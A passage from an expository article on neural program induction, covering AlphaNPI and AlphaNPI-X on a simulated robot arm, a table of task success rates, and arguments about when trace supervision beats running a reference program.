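An inspector of AlphaNPI has no recorded trace to check individual steps against, only the tests at the end of each program. If a sweep ends with the pointers in the wrong place, that program's test can catch the error, but any route to the right place passes. AlphaNPI works out the steps in between itself, so to check that it follows a particular procedure, an inspector would have to write a reference program.

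### Learned actions on a robot arm

Pierrot and colleagues' search tries out actions and then resets the environment, which is easy with a list of numbers but not with a physical robot. Pierrot, Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control*, adapted the system to a simulated robot arm that moves and stacks four colored blocks. Their version, AlphaNPI-X, learns in three stages:

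1. It learns 20 basic programs by trial and error, such as "stack block 2 on block 3".
2. It learns to predict where the blocks will be after each of these programs.
3. It learns seven larger programs by tree search, using the predictions in place of the simulated robot.

The researchers ran each of the larger programs 100 times, and averaged the results for programs that take a color as an argument:

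| Task | Network alone | One plan made at the start | New plan after each basic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks of one color to their zone | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack all blocks of one color in their zone | 82% | 92% | 94% |
| Move every block to its color's zone | 2% | 54% | 63% |
| Stack the blocks by color in their zones | 1% | 25% | 38% |
| Stack all four blocks | 2% | 19% | 31% |

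Two standard reinforcement learning methods never succeeded at any of these tasks, so the results are an advance for a system without demonstrations. The system is still far from reliable on the harder tasks. Making new plans along the way helps because the predictions become less accurate over a long sequence.

The log is also less informative than AlphaNPI's, because the name of a basic program gives only the intended result. When the log records "stack block 2 on block 3", the arm may have dropped the block, so an inspector has to check the blocks' positions after every basic program. The steps may also be wasteful. One solution found in training used more moves than necessary but passed the final test. Pierrot and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the library of programs in advance is still a strong requirement.

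### Why not just run the reference program?

*Reduced-Information Program Learning*, a research request from OpenAI, gives the main objection to trace supervision, which is that most interesting problems have no traces available and anyone with detailed traces would probably already know how to solve the problem. The request therefore asks for models that can learn from the least specific traces possible.

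For addition and sorting, the reference program is a better choice than a neural executor. It is exact, it runs far faster, and people can read it and prove it correct. An inspector who checks every step has to run it anyway. The NPI takes more than 3,000 steps to sort 20 numbers, and each step involves at least 780,000 multiplications in its two-layer LSTM, for a total of more than 2 billion. Ordinary bubble sort makes 380 comparisons to do the same job.

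The objection is weaker when the input is an image. In Reed and de Freitas's car task, the software that renders the training images has the exact camera angle, so an ordinary program can use it to generate correct training traces. Nobody has that angle for a new photograph, so the network can process the photograph but the reference program can't. For the same reason, an inspector can't use the reference program to check the network's steps on that photograph unless someone measures the angle separately.

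A compromise that keeps more of the procedure checkable is to combine readable algorithms with learned functions for perception and train both together, as in *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016). An inspector can check a readable algorithm like any other program and concentrate on testing the perception. For many tasks with images, this seems better than training one network to handle both the algorithm and the perception.

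Human demonstrations may also lack a reference program, because people can often do a task without being able to write down the rules. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* gives the example of a cloud administrator whose actions leave traces but whose complete program exists only in the administrator's mind. Xu and colleagues used videos of a task to tell their robot what to do, but their training still relied on annotations of how each task divides into subtasks.

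An inspector can use a person's demonstrations to check only the runs that the person performed. For a new input, someone would have to ask the person again, and people make mistakes. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* avoids some of this by turning demonstrations into an explicit program that an inspector can read before anyone runs it. A neural executor makes most sense when the demonstrated behavior is too irregular for such a program.

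Another reply is that checking can be much easier than generating the steps. Certificates, invariants and AlphaNPI's tests all rely on this. A short program can test whether a robot arm has stacked four blocks, even though a program to control the arm would be difficult to write and no reference version exists. But the test covers only the result, so an arm that knocked over a glass on the way would still pass unless the test also checked the glass.

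Some researchers also want the network to learn something more general from the traces. According to *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), most datasets for training language models on code treat it as fixed text and rarely use information about how it runs. Traces could help a model reason about code. In that case the reference program is the Python interpreter, which already exists and can label as many runs as needed. Nobody intends the model to replace it. A model can also learn from traces of known programs and then write new programs. A review published by NeurIPS describes a system that first predicts an execution trace from input–output examples and then turns the trace into code. It performed better than a system that went straight from the examples to code. The user of such a system needs no traces and can run and test the code it produces.

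Tasks that an ordinary program can already solve are useful for research because the program gives the correct answer at every step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi could show exactly when their networks for breadth-first search first marked a node too early, because they knew which nodes the search should have reached. On a task without a reference program, they might have missed the same error. But the tasks with the best labels also have short, exact rules, so a training method that works on them may do much worse on photographs or human demonstrations, where errors are harder to detect.
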